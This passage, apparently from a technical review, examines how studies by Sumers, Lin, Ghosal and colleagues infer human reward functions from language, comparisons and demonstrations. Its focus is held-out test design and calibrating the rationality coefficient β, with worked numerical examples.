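The third program is a neural network that must learn to interpret remarks. It takes the teacher's words and a count of the objects the learner collected, and outputs a value for each of the nine combinations of colour and shape. It maps feedback directly to rewards, so its model of the human is only implicit. The network averages its representations of the words, so it ignores their order. It did badly on negative descriptions, which were rare in the data. Researchers now have much better tools for interpreting remarks. *ROSETTA*, a framework presented in 2026, uses foundation models to interpret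 unrestricted remarks and write the reward function as code.

Only the network needed training on games with known rewards. Most learners had done well, so a network trained on all the games might learn to predict that whatever the learner collected was good. Sumers and colleagues therefore discarded high-scoring games until positive and negative scores balanced, which left 388 episodes from 98 teachers.

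They then copied each episode under all 36 reward functions, changing the teacher's remarks and the count of collected objects to match. For example, if a teacher wrote that pink squares were great, and another reward function gives yellow circles the role of pink squares, they changed the remark in that copy to say that yellow circles were great. This turned 388 episodes into 13,968.

The copied data also pairs every teacher with every reward function. In the original data, holding out a reward function would mean holding out everyone who had taught it. Sumers and colleagues split both the teachers and the reward functions into ten parts, using eight for training, one for deciding when to stop training and one for testing, and repeated this over ten folds. In each fold, the network trained on about 78 teachers and 29 reward functions and was tested on about ten other teachers and three or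 four other reward functions.

### Replayed, live and pooled feedback

The programs first received recorded feedback from the human pairs, one teacher at a time. Sumers and colleagues then recruited 148 new teachers for a live test and paired each with one of the programs. In a third test, each program learned from episodes drawn at random from the whole collection and then played 100 new levels. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score.

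| Learner | Replayed, one teacher | Live, one teacher | Live teachers | Pooled teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 46 | 40.5 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47 | 52.5 |
| Network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 55 | 47.6 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | 104 | – |

The pragmatic program came close to the human learners in live play. The comparison is rough because the human learners also saw their score after each level and were recruited through a different site.

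Ten scores from one pair are not independent, so in the published analysis Sumers and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which allows for differences between pairs. Scores rose over successive levels (p < 0.001). Across replayed and live games, the pragmatic program beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) and the network by 11.5 points (3.7 to 19.4). The literal program beat the network by an estimated 3.8 points, but this difference could easily be due to chance (−4.3 to 11.8).

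The regression showed no overall difference between live and replayed games (p = 0.94), though scores rose faster over the levels in live games (p = 0.02). In another version of the paper, Sumers and colleagues used an ordinary linear regression and found an overall advantage for live play (p < 0.0001). That regression left out terms for pairs and for faster improvement in live games, and either omission could explain the different result.

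The network's average still rose by almost ten points in live play, compared with four or five for the other two programs. Sumers and colleagues suggest that live teachers adjusted their language when the network misunderstood them, which a recorded teacher cannot do. The live teachers were new to the network, but their reward functions may not have been, so live play did not clearly test the network on held-out reward functions. Sumers and colleagues say that they matched each network to its held-out teachers and rewards in all *offline* testing, but they do not say this about live play.

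### Why pooling teachers helped the network

The network scored 25.3 with one recorded teacher at a time and 47.6 with pooled feedback. Sumers and colleagues attribute the gap to individual habits of speech, since the network did very poorly with several teachers who used unusual language.

If the network misinterprets a teacher's way of speaking, it will probably do so again in the next episode, so more feedback from that teacher does not correct the error. With many teachers, the errors differ and partly cancel. Suppose each estimate of an object's value contains two independent errors, one due to the teacher and one due to the remark, each with a variance of 1. The average of ten remarks then has an error variance of 1 + 1/10 = 1.1 if they all come from one teacher, and (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2 if each comes from a different teacher.

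Teachers' habits of speech probably explain only part of the gain from pooling. A random draw from the collection can put late-game feedback first, while a replayed teacher always starts with a beginner. Praise for a well-played level may reveal more about the values than criticism of a poor one. The literal and pragmatic programs, whose rules do not come from training on these teachers, also gained 10 and 14 points respectively from pooling. The network gained 22, so it seems to have been more sensitive to individual teachers.

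A household robot would usually learn from one or a few people, so the single-teacher scores better indicate how well the network would work for a new user. On those scores, the network did no better than the literal program.

### How new the held-out reward functions were

In all 36 reward functions, colour determines the sign of the reward and shape determines its size. A held-out function only assigns the roles in a new combination. Pink is the good colour in 12 of the 36 functions, and each fold removes seven or eight functions from training, so the training set always includes at least four in which pink is good. The same is true of every other colour and shape in every role.

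Even the values of particular objects are rarely new. If pink squares are worth 8 to 10 points in a held-out function, they are worth the same in three other functions. A random split would leave at least one of those three in the training data more than 99% of the time. The network therefore has to predict a new combination of nine values that it has almost certainly seen before.

The copying makes the test easier still. The training data includes copies of remarks with "pink", "blue" and "yellow" swapped, and the right answers changed to match. This trains the network to treat the colour words alike, and a network that does so will handle the held-out functions about as well as the others. The copying helps a program that has to learn from 388 episodes, but it makes success on the held-out functions weak evidence about how the program would handle other kinds of reward.

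A more demanding test would change the structure of the reward function. For example, blue might be good only on squares, or the third object of the same colour might be worth nothing. The network could not represent the second example, because it outputs one fixed value for each kind of object.

Researchers still use "unseen" for rewards that are close to the training ones. *One Model for All* (2026) trains a language model to balance several objectives according to user-supplied weights, and tests it on weights that were not in the training set. The training set included the extremes, where all the weight is on one objective, so the paper describes the test as interpolation. The model does not infer the weights from feedback, but "interpolation" would also describe the test on the 36 permuted reward functions.

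The copies also rest on the assumption that a teacher with a different reward function would have said the same things with the colours and shapes exchanged. A held-out reward function is meant to test that assumption, but Sumers and colleagues could not test it on the same person because each teacher had only one reward function. Ghosal and colleagues later gave each of seven people several reward functions, which made such a test possible, although they held out only reward functions and not people.

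### What a joint split can attribute

When both the teachers and the reward functions are new, a good score supports the claim that the method will work for new users who want new things. A poor score is harder to interpret, because either the new teachers or the new reward functions could be responsible.

Suppose a network scores 50 with familiar teachers and familiar rewards, and 25 when both are new. If it scores 48 when only the rewards are new, it has trouble with new teachers; if it scores 27, it has trouble with new rewards. The joint test gives 25 in both cases, so researchers also need to test new rewards and new teachers separately. They need the score with both familiar too, since a network might do poorly even then.

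Sumers and colleagues report only the test in which both the rewards and the teachers were new. Their pooled test also used held-out teachers and held-out rewards, yet the network scored 47.6, so new rewards alone cannot have kept the score down to 25.3. The lower score more likely came from relying on a single unfamiliar teacher, as one would expect when the rewards are so similar and the teachers' language is so varied.

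### Inferring preferences from flight bookings

Lin and colleagues used far more varied reward functions. In their game, a "user" and an "assistant" see three flights, each described by eight features such as airline, price and number of stops. The user gets a reward function with a randomly drawn weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, and is asked to pretend that these are their real preferences. In the first round, the user describes the flight they want. Each of the next five rounds has new flights, and the assistant can either guess which one the user wants or ask for another description.

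A correct guess added 25 points, a request for help deducted 20 and a wrong guess deducted 100. This gave users a reason to reveal general preferences as well as identify the current flight. Some did so at length, while others wrote things like "jetblue one". The pairs produced 2,568 remarks over 813 games.

The difficulty is that a remark can do two jobs. If someone asks for the JetBlue flight, they may like JetBlue, or they may want the most expensive flight and use the airline's name to pick it out. Lin and colleagues' human model allows for both:

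P(remark | reward function, flights) = α × P(remark as a way to pick out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(remark as a description of the preferences)

They set α to 0.5. For the first part, they set the rationality coefficient to infinity, which assumes that the user always refers to the best flight. They fitted language models to the training games to get the probabilities, then used Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the eight weights after each remark.

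Suppose that two reward functions are equally likely at first, one favouring JetBlue and the other favouring expensive flights, and that the only JetBlue flight is also the most expensive. Both reward functions lead to the same flight, so either user would pick it out as "the JetBlue flight" with the same probability, say 0.3. As a description of preferences, the phrase might have a probability of 0.4 for the user who prefers JetBlue and 0.05 for the other. The full model gives the phrase probabilities of 0.35 and 0.175, which raises the probability that the user prefers JetBlue from 0.50 to 0.67. A model based only on picking out the flight would leave it at 0.50, and one based only on describing preferences would raise it to 0.89.

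To score a model, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and counted how often the best flight under the inferred weights was also the best under the true weights. Random guessing would match a third of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on new flights |
|---|---|
| Full model | 59.1% |
| Descriptions of preferences only | 57.8% |
| References to flights only | 52.8% |
| Full model, but without modelling how the user chooses among possible remarks | 53.6% |
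| Three of the eight weights known exactly, the rest unknown | 60.2% |

The full model did about as well as someone who knew only three of the eight weights. Its lead over the descriptions-only model was statistically significant but small, and came mainly from games with many remarks. When results were split by number of remarks, the lead was significant only at five or more, where there were fewer than 50 cases. People tended to repeat their strongest preferences, so later descriptions added little, while each new choice of flight still gave some information about all the features.

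The model also had room to improve. The part that identifies the flight a remark refers to was right 74% of the time. An idealised version that always used whichever of the two parts gave the more accurate result reached 62.9% accuracy.

### Whether the flight preferences were new

Lin and colleagues report "held-out" accuracy, where "held-out" refers to the flights rather than the reward functions. They drew reward functions at random and do not mention checking that the ones in the evaluation games were absent from the training games.

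Almost all of the evaluation reward functions must have been new. Five possible weights for each of eight features give 390,625 reward functions, so there is about an 85% chance that none of the 91 evaluation games shares its reward function with any of the 722 other games. However, about six in ten evaluation functions should match at least one of the others on six or more of the eight features. The test still measures interpolation, since every weight on every feature appears in training, but the model has to handle far more combinations than the network in the shapes game.

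The players in the evaluation set are less likely to have been new. Each pair played six games with six reward functions, and Lin and colleagues split the data by game rather than by player, so a pair's best game could go into the evaluation set while its other five went into training. The study therefore comes closer to testing new goals for familiar people than for new ones.

### The effect of evaluating on the best games

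A bigger problem is that Lin and colleagues chose the 91 games with the highest scores for evaluation. A game scores well when a human assistant can work out the user's preferences from the remarks, so the 59.1% accuracy is for users whom another person understood well. The model would probably do worse with vague or inattentive users.

Selection may also have changed the mix of reward functions. A strong preference for one airline and little else is easier to explain in a sentence than eight competing preferences. If the simpler functions led to higher scores, they are over-represented in the evaluation set relative to the random draw.

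However, requests for help lower the score, so high-scoring games tend to contain fewer remarks, which gives the model less to learn from in each game.

Testing on the best games may also have skewed the comparison between models. An assistant can guess correctly in later rounds only if the user has revealed something general, so the best games probably contain more descriptions of preferences than ordinary ones. That would favour the descriptions-only model and make the first part of the full model look less useful than it is. A random split would have avoided these problems, and Lin and colleagues could still have reported results on the best games separately to show how the model performs with clear instructions.

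### Later versions of the flight task

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) simplified the task to four features and replaced the remarks with simulated users' choices of flight. This left 624 possible reward functions, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. After five rounds, the program predicted 81% of a user's choices among new flights. The language model Gemma 2 predicted 37%, rising to 76% after it was trained to imitate the program's recommendations.

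The training data included ten interactions for each of the 624 reward functions, so the 76% is a result for new flights under rewards seen in training. Qiu and colleagues also tested the model on problems with different features, whose rewards could not have been in the training data. It predicted 66% of choices among hotels, compared with 37% for the original model. This is a bigger change from training than a new combination of familiar weights, but the domain and the rewards both changed, so the results don't show which caused the fall from 76% to 66%.

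Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined two of these trained models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The model trained on the exact program's recommendations agreed with that program 84% of the time, and the one trained on the users' true choices agreed with it 69% of the time. They then estimated each model's beliefs about the user's preferences from its internal activity, and used an exact decision rule to choose flights based on those beliefs. The first model's own recommendations were about as good as its beliefs allowed. The second model's beliefs contained information that its recommendations did not use, so a test of its choices alone would underestimate how much it had inferred about the reward function.

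## The leave-one-reward-out study with seven people, 2022 to 2023

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether what they had learned about a person still held when that person's goal changed. They gave each of seven people five reward functions, fitted β on the feedback for four of these and used that β to infer the fifth. They posted the study online in 2022 and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in June 2023.

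They wanted to know whether fitting β gives better inferences than assuming β = 1. The comparison matters because many researchers leave β out of the noisy-choice formula, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting it to 1. The learning program in *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) still assumes a β of 1, although the simulated people it learns from have a β of 20.

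### What the participants did

Participants had 25 time steps to move the marker across the ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles to the goal in the bottom-right corner. Reaching the goal earned them a bonus of 250 points and ended the scoring. Ghosal and colleagues chose this bonus so that the best path always ended at the goal but was not always the shortest. The shortest path from the top-left corner takes 18 moves, which leaves up to seven steps for detours.

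Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstration interface difficult. Participants steered the marker with the arrow keys while the screen showed the points for each colour, the current score and the number of steps taken. They could study the grid for as long as they liked before pressing a key to start. The marker then moved six times a second, so a full demonstration lasted about four seconds. If they pressed nothing during a step, the marker kept moving in its last direction.

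The study made the comparisons easy. Participants saw two computer-generated paths drawn on the grid, with a count of the steps each path spent on each colour, and had unlimited time to pick the better one. They could get the exact answer by multiplying the counts by the points.

Each participant practised both tasks for as long as they wanted, then gave 25 demonstrations followed by 25 comparisons. Each set of 25 was split into five blocks of five, one block for each reward function, with an alert whenever the function changed.

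The fixed order makes it harder to say why one kind of feedback was more reliable than the other. By the time participants compared paths, they had played 25 rounds on the same grids, so they may have benefited from practice or been tired. The order does not directly favour fitted β over β = 1, because both methods received the same feedback, but it could still affect the fit. If someone improved during the demonstrations, a β fitted on the last four blocks would overstate their reliability in the first block.

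The participants were 21 to 58 years old, with an average age of 28. They received $105 in total, an average of $15 each, for about 45 minutes. Their pay depended on time, not points, unlike in the experiments by Ho and colleagues and by Sumers and colleagues.

Ghosal and colleagues also told participants that their feedback would help an artificial agent infer a reward function. This may have encouraged the kind of teaching detours that Ho and colleagues observed, which the human model would treat as errors. In a 2020 study of this kind of mismatch by Milli and Dragan, cited by Kaufmann and colleagues, a learner that wrongly assumed people were playing for points did better than one that wrongly assumed they were teaching. The user study assumed that people were playing for points, which is the safer assumption by that result.

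The published description does not list the five reward functions or specify whether all participants had the same ones, so anyone who repeats the study will have to choose their own.

### Two formulas, one for each kind of feedback

For a comparison, the human model is the noisy-choice formula with the two paths as the options. For a demonstration, it multiplies the probabilities of the moves that the person made:

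P(demonstration) = product over steps t of exp(β × Q_t(move)) ÷ [sum of exp(β × Q_t) over all the moves available at step t]

Q_t(move) = points for the move + γ × average of V_{t+1} over the squares where it might lead

V_t(square) = average of [Q_t(move) − log P(move)] over the moves the person might make there

Here γ discounts later points, and the subscript t is needed because the number of steps is limited. A detour to a good colour may be worthwhile with ten steps left but lose 250 points with two left. When β is 1, V is the same logarithm of a sum that Reddy and colleagues used. At other values of β, the usual version of this model divides log P(move) by β, but the published formula does not. Anyone replicating the study should therefore state which version they use.

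The formula for demonstrations fits this interface imperfectly. A participant who presses a key too late always errs by going straight past the turn, but the formula makes mistakes more likely when they lose little reward, whatever their direction. The study therefore tested whether a single noise level is useful for people whose errors do not follow the formula.

The accuracy implied by β = 1 also depends on the size of the rewards. The squares of the four numbers sum to one, so no tile is worth more than one point. Suppose blue is worth 0.8 and one path crosses five blue tiles where the other crosses five neutral ones. The gap is four points, and with β = 1 the model predicts that the person will pick the better path 98% of the time. That is a reasonable guess for an untimed comparison but optimistic for someone steering at six steps a second. If the rewards had been ten times as large,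 β = 1 would have implied almost perfect choices.

If the fit includes the 250-point bonus alongside tiles worth at most one point, a few failures to reach the goal could determine β by themselves. Suppose a participant has two possible moves at the last step, one of which reaches the goal, and picks that one 19 times in 20. The best-fitting β would be ln 19 ÷ 250, or about 0.012. With that β, the model predicts that the participant would choose the path with five blue tiles only 51% of the time, so their demonstrations would reveal almost nothing about colour. The published description does not say how the fit handled the bonus or how many demonstrations reached the goal.

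### Fitting β by maximum likelihood

For each participant and each kind of feedback, the four fitting reward functions supply 20 pieces of feedback. The fitted β is the value that makes these 20 most probable:

fitted β = the β that maximises the sum of log P(feedback | assigned reward function, β) over the 20 pieces

A computer can find the maximum with a simple search. For comparisons, the solution also has a simple interpretation. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

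points earned by the person's choices = points that the formula predicts for someone with that β

Suppose one path is worth one point more than the other in each of 20 comparisons, and the person picks the better path 12 times. For the formula to match that rate, exp(β) ÷ [exp(β) + 1] must equal 0.6, so β = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

Twenty comparisons like these do not determine β very precisely. The approximate standard error is

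1 ÷ square root of [sum of gap² × p × (1 − p)]

where p is the probability of a correct choice. With a gap of one point and p = 0.6, this gives 0.46, which is larger than the estimate itself, and the data are compatible with β = 1. With gaps of four points, the same person would choose correctly about 84% of the time and the standard error would fall to 0.15. With gaps of 20 points they would almost never make a mistake, and 20 correct answers would put no upper limit on β. The most informative calibration questions are hard enough for the person to get some of them wrong, but not so hard that they are guessing.

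A demonstration contains up to 25 moves, so 20 demonstrations may provide several hundred choices. The β for demonstrations should therefore vary less by chance than the β for comparisons, although one late key press can spoil several moves in a row.

### One fold, step by step

For the fold that holds out a participant's fifth reward function, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside the five demonstrations and five comparisons for the fifth reward function.
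2. Fit one β to the 20 demonstrations for the other four reward functions, and another β to the 20 comparisons.
3. Infer the fifth reward function from the five held-out demonstrations with Bayes' rule, using the β fitted for demonstrations.
4. Compute the normalised regret of this estimate.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with β = 1 and the same five demonstrations.
6. Do the same with the five held-out comparisons, and then with a selection from both kinds of feedback.

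Ghosal and colleagues then held out each of the other four reward functions in turn, which gave five trials per participant and 35 in total.

To continue the example, suppose that β is 0.41 and that only two candidates, A and B, remain for the fifth reward function. The two start out equally likely. In each of five new comparisons, A scores one path a point higher and B scores the other path a point higher. The person picks the path that A scores higher four times and the path that B scores higher once.

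Each choice of A's favourite multiplies the odds for A by exp(β), and the choice of B's favourite divides them by the same amount. Three of the four choices for A are left after one cancels out:

odds for A = exp(β × (4 − 1)) = exp(3β)

With the fitted β, the odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, so A has a probability of 0.77. With β = 1, the odds are about 20 to 1 and the probability is 0.95. If the person chooses correctly 60% of the time, A will be wrong in 23% of such cases, whereas someone who assumes β = 1 would expect it to be wrong in only 5%.

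A ranks first with both values of β, so in this example fitting β changes the researcher's confidence but not the best guess. Fitting can change the best guess when some mistakes are larger than others. Suppose the person picks the path that A scores two points higher in four comparisons, and the path that A scores four points lower in the fifth. B scores both paths equally in all five comparisons. The table shows the probability of these five choices under each candidate.

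| Assumed β | Probability under A | Probability under B | More likely candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (fitted) | 0.038 | 0.031 | A, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.031 | B, by 2.9 to 1 |

At β = 1, one four-point mistake is so improbable that it outweighs four choices in A's favour. The inferred reward function then gives equal reward to paths that differ by several points under A, and an agent that acts on it could lose those points. Fitting β should prevent this kind of error when people are less reliable than the default value implies.

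Researchers can also protect against large mistakes by changing the formula. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2017 method that assumes people follow the noisy-choice model 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random. Any wrong answer in a comparison then has a probability of at least 5%, however many points it loses. In the example above, this puts A slightly ahead again even with β = 1. Researchers still have to choose the 10% rate of random answers, and one way to fit it would be to use known rewards.

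### Letting the program choose the feedback

In the third condition, a program selected which feedback to learn from. Before each selection, it calculated how much each possible question would be expected to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function:

information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Uncertainty here is Shannon entropy, which is one bit when two candidates are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. The average covers every answer the person might give, each weighted by the probability the program assigns to it. A comparison has only two possible answers, so the program can compute the gain exactly. For demonstrations, Ghosal and colleagues approximated the gain by simulating a few demonstrations for each starting square and candidate reward function.

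In this condition the program uses β both to predict which question will be informative and to interpret the answer. Suppose again that two candidate reward functions are equally likely, and that each rates a different option higher by one point. If β is 1, one choice provides 0.16 bits of information on average. A demonstration that contains ten such choices provides more information than a single comparison, so a program that assumes β = 1 for both kinds of feedback will ask for the demonstration.

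Suppose calibration gives a β of 0.41 for a person's demonstrations, and the same person gets 19 out of 20 comparisons right, for a β of about 2.9. One move in a demonstration then provides only 0.03 bits, and ten moves provide at most 0.29. A comparison provides 0.71 bits, so the program should request a comparison rather than a demonstration. With the default β, it would request the demonstration, which is less reliable, and give it too much weight.

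The participants had given all their feedback in fixed blocks, so the program presumably selected from their recorded answers to the ten held-out questions. Ghosal and colleagues do not say how many answers it selected, but it may have been five, since elsewhere in the paper they infer each reward function from five pieces of feedback.

The program set one β for all demonstrations and another for all comparisons. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also chooses comparisons by information gain, but gives each feature of the reward function its own β in each question. For a robot arm, the features might be its speed and its distance from a table. The robot chooses these β values before asking, based on which features it expects the person to attend to. The values are therefore assumptions, and Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β to replace such assumptions with data.

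### The results

Ghosal and colleagues plot each condition's average regret over the 35 trials, with error bars of one standard error, but do not give the averages as numbers. They compared fitted β with β = 1 using a two-tailed paired t-test, which checks whether the average per-trial difference in regret is further from zero than chance would explain.

| Feedback used to infer the held-out reward function | Average regret with fitted β, compared with β = 1 | p-value |
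|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | Lower | 0.02 |
| Five comparisons | No worse | 0.34 |
| Active selection from both | Lower, with a particularly large benefit | 0.0001 |

If the test treated all 35 trials as separate observations, these p-values correspond to an average difference in regret of about 0.4 standard deviations for demonstrations, 0.2 for comparisons and 0.7 for active selection. The standard deviation here measures how much the difference varied between trials. The trials are not independent, because they come from only seven people. These figures describe how consistent the benefit was, and cannot be converted into an amount of regret without the missing averages.

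The demonstration result is the study's clearest evidence that calibration carries over to a new goal. The fitted β came from other reward functions, the participants were people rather than programs, and their errors did not follow the model. Still, the interface made demonstrations hard, so the default of β = 1 was probably too high. The study shows that fitting can correct such a default, but a researcher who guessed a lower β after watching a few demonstrations might have gained as much. The study did not include such a guess as a baseline.

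The result for active selection is harder to interpret. If the fitted β values reflected the greater reliability of comparisons, the program could have selected exactly the five comparisons used in the second condition. With default β, it would have used more demonstrations. Much of the difference could then come from using comparisons instead of demonstrations, a choice that an experimenter who knew how difficult the interface was could have made without fitting anything. The published tests compare fitted and default β within each condition, not active selection with comparisons alone, so the p-value of 0.0001 is not evidence that active selection is better than just asking for comparisons.

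The size of the regret also depends on whether the bonus for reaching the goal is included. Suppose that the best path earns 260 points with the bonus, the inferred reward function leads to a path that earns 245, and random movement earns 20 on average. The regret is 15/240, or about 0.06. Without the bonus, the three amounts become 10, −5 and 0, and the regret is 1.5. As long as both plans reach the goal, this choice does not affect which value of β did better on a trial, but it changes how much that trial contributes to the average, so a replication should report regret both with and without the bonus.

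Few researchers have followed up this comparison of feedback types with more studies of people. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz et al., 2025) studied six kinds of feedback in ten environments, but used simulated feedback. Simulation allows many more trials, but the researcher has to decide in advance how reliable each kind of feedback is, which the user study set out to measure.

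### Why fitting made little difference for comparisons

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the result for comparisons to the participants' accuracy. With unlimited time and the colour counts in front of them, people chose almost optimally, so how the model treated mistakes mattered less.

The formula supports this explanation. If someone always picks the better path, the true reward function ranks every chosen path at least as high as the rejected one. As β grows large, no candidate can fit the choices better, and Ghosal and colleagues show that the true function remains a best-fitting candidate at any β if one considers only which options the person chose. A β of 1 is then too low, but this mainly makes the program less confident than it could be. In the earlier example, five out of five choices for A would give odds of 148 to 1 with β = 1. A higher β would raise the odds, but there is little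 left to gain.

Some comparisons may also have provided little information about the colours. If only one of the two paths reached the goal, the 250 points would make that path better under every candidate reward function. The person's answer would be correct and easy to predict but would not help to distinguish the candidates, whatever the value of β. Ghosal and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

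With 35 trials, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or loss, so a p-value of 0.34 does not establish that the two methods perform equally well. The result also does not show that comparisons never need calibration, because people would make more mistakes if the paths had similar scores, if they had a time limit, or if the screen did not show colour counts. People may also be careful on some comparisons and careless on others, which a single β cannot represent. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses this by letting β vary between comparisons of language-model outputs according to how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

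The fit also has no best finite β if a participant gets all 20 calibration comparisons right. When the options are one point apart, the probability of 20 correct answers is 0.002 at β = 1, 0.87 at β = 5 and 0.999 at β = 10, and it keeps rising towards 1. A program that accepted an infinite β would rule out the true reward function after one wrong answer on the held-out task. In practice the search for β needs an upper limit, and that limit determines how much the first mistake lowers the probability of the true reward function.

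Ghosal and colleagues do not report what limit they used for people or how many participants made no mistakes. A simple remedy is to add two imaginary answers to the calibration data, one correct and one wrong. Twenty correct answers out of 20 then become 21 out of 22, and the fitted β is ln 21, about 3.0. A one-point mistake on the held-out reward function would divide the odds in favour of the true candidate by 21, and a few correct answers could reverse that.

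## Whether a noise level fitted on some rewards suits others

Calibration on four reward functions helps with a fifth only if the person makes similar errors under all five. The user study collected too little feedback per function to show how much β varied within one person. In simulation, Ghosal and colleagues could calculate the best-fitting β for each reward function exactly, as if they had unlimited demonstrations.

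### How the best-fitting β changes with the goal

The simulated people moved around a coloured grid like the one in the user study, except that moves sometimes went astray at random. They chose moves by the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, but each misjudged what the moves were worth:

- A person with *myopia* discounts later rewards too steeply.
- A person with *extremal bias* judges a path by its most rewarding moment rather than its total.
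- A person with *optimism* overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and one with *pessimism* overestimates the chance of bad ones.

These errors are systematic, so no value of β describes them exactly. Ghosal and colleagues calculated the closest β for each of the 1,000 candidate reward functions. This value varied little under myopia and much more under optimism.

Their formula for optimism suggests why:

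believed probability of an outcome ∝ true probability × exp(τ × value of the outcome)

An optimist has a positive τ and a pessimist has a negative one. Suppose an optimist with τ = 2 has a 10% chance of slipping onto a red tile. If slipping loses them one point, they estimate that chance at about 1.5%. If it loses them a tenth of a point, they estimate it at about 8%. The same person can therefore look reckless under one reward function and sensible under another. A myopic person's discount factor, by contrast, stays the same whatever the rewards are.

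Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on feedback for four randomly chosen reward functions, then used it to infer another reward function from five demonstrations. They compared this with the default of β = 1 and with an ideal method that knew the person's exact bias. Fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias, though often not to the level of the ideal method. It did not help under optimism, where regret rose as the bias grew stronger. The benefit also depended on the kind of feedback. For myopic people, fitting β clearly improved inference from comparisons but made little difference when the feedback was the moment the person stopped a robot.

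People may also have several biases at once. For simulated people with both myopia and extremal bias, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the true model of the biases. Fitting β therefore achieved about four fifths of the true model's improvement over the default, without requiring the researcher to identify either bias. The standard errors are large, at 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10. The gap between the fitted β and the true model could easily be chance, and the gain over the default is less than two standard errors if the results are independent. Fitting had also helped with each of these biases separately, so this result is not evidence about combinations that include optimism.

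### Why a stable β is not enough

If someone moves at random whatever their goal, the best-fitting β is 0 under every reward function. It therefore transfers perfectly, but their moves provide no information about what they want.

Severe myopia gave a similar result. With a discount factor of 0.1, a reward's weight falls tenfold with each further step into the future. The fitted β hardly varied between reward functions, and the noisy-choice model matched the behaviour closely. Yet inference with the fitted β was worse than with the true model, because every candidate reward function matched the behaviour about equally well. Presumably, a model that assumes full foresight can fit such short-sighted moves only with a β near zero, where it predicts nearly random moves for every candidate. Under extremal bias, fitting also fell short of the ideal method at the settings where β varied least.

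Ghosal and colleagues measured how far each candidate's predictions were from the person's behaviour with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a single move, this is the average of

log [P(move | person's actual behaviour) ÷ P(move | candidate)]

over the moves the person might make. It is zero when the predictions are perfect. Inference depends on how much the divergence differs between candidates, because on average each move adds that difference to the log of the odds:

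log odds for A over B after n moves ≈ starting log odds + n × (divergence of B − divergence of A)

If the divergence is 0.50 for A and 0.51 for B, a hundred moves yield odds of only 2.7 to 1 for A. The odds would be the same if the divergences were 0.01 and 0.02, so inference can fail whether the noisy-choice model fits well or badly. All the candidates fit well under severe myopia, and all fit about equally badly under extreme optimism or pessimism (τ = 40 or −40).

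Even when candidates differ greatly, the closest one may not be the true one. More feedback then makes the researcher more certain of the wrong answer.

### Why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it

Ghosal and colleagues advise researchers who cannot estimate β accurately to err on the low side. They support this advice with three propositions.

**Even if the person never makes a mistake, another reward function can fit their choices better than the true one.** A low β would be harmless with a perfect chooser if the true function always fitted at least as well, whatever β the researcher assumed, but the proof of this leaves out the denominator of the noisy-choice formula. Suppose a blue tile is worth 0.6 and a cyan tile 0.8, and someone correctly picks a path with one extra blue tile. At β = 1, this choice has a probability of 0.65 under the true reward function, but 0.73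 under a candidate that scores blue at 1 and cyan at 0. However, a correct choice between two paths always has a probability of at least one half under the true reward function, so it can never count heavily against that function. Such distortions should also tend to cancel out over a varied set of choices.

**The researcher becomes more confident as the assumed β increases.** One can rewrite the noisy-choice formula as

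P(choice | reward function) = 1 ÷ [1 + sum of exp(β × (reward of other option − reward of chosen option)) over the other options]

At β = 0, the observed choice is equally probable under every reward function, so it does not change the researcher's beliefs. As β grows, the probability of the choice approaches zero under any candidate that ranks another option above it. The researcher's belief therefore concentrates on the candidates under which the choice is optimal, even if it was not optimal under the true reward function.

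**If the person makes a mistake, the probability of their choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as β increases.** The bound is

P(mistaken choice | true reward function) ≤ exp(−β × points lost)

A β that is too low therefore mostly slows the researcher in reaching the right answer, while one that is too high can lead the researcher to rule that answer out after the person makes a single mistake. This matches the simulations with myopic people, where lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought its results closer to those of the fitted β and raising it to 5 made them worse.

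*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence from a different inference method. The experiments simulated four experts, ranging from random to optimal, and the method learned from each expert under each of the four experts' β values. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a β below the true one. With up to 15 demonstrations, the true value mattered more, but a slight underestimate still seemed better than an overestimate. The score was the probability the learned model gave to the best action, so these results concern predicted behaviour rather than regret.

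Underestimating β can still hurt the results when a program chooses which feedback to request. In one simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A program that assumed β = 1 for all three underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons, and correcting the β it used to choose questions mattered a great deal. When the program instead assumed β = 10, every true value was lower and demonstrations were the most reliable, correcting the β it used to interpret the answers mattered more. A researcher who combines several kinds of feedback needs to get their relative reliability right, which setting a low β for all of them does not do.

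### Biases that help inference and biases that hurt it

A bias can make behaviour more informative if the researcher knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight ways of departing from perfect planning, including random noise, myopia, optimism and loss aversion. They generated 20 small random tasks, each with 64 candidate reward functions, and used the exact model of each simulated person to infer the rewards. For every bias except loss aversion, at least one strength led to better inference than perfect planning did.

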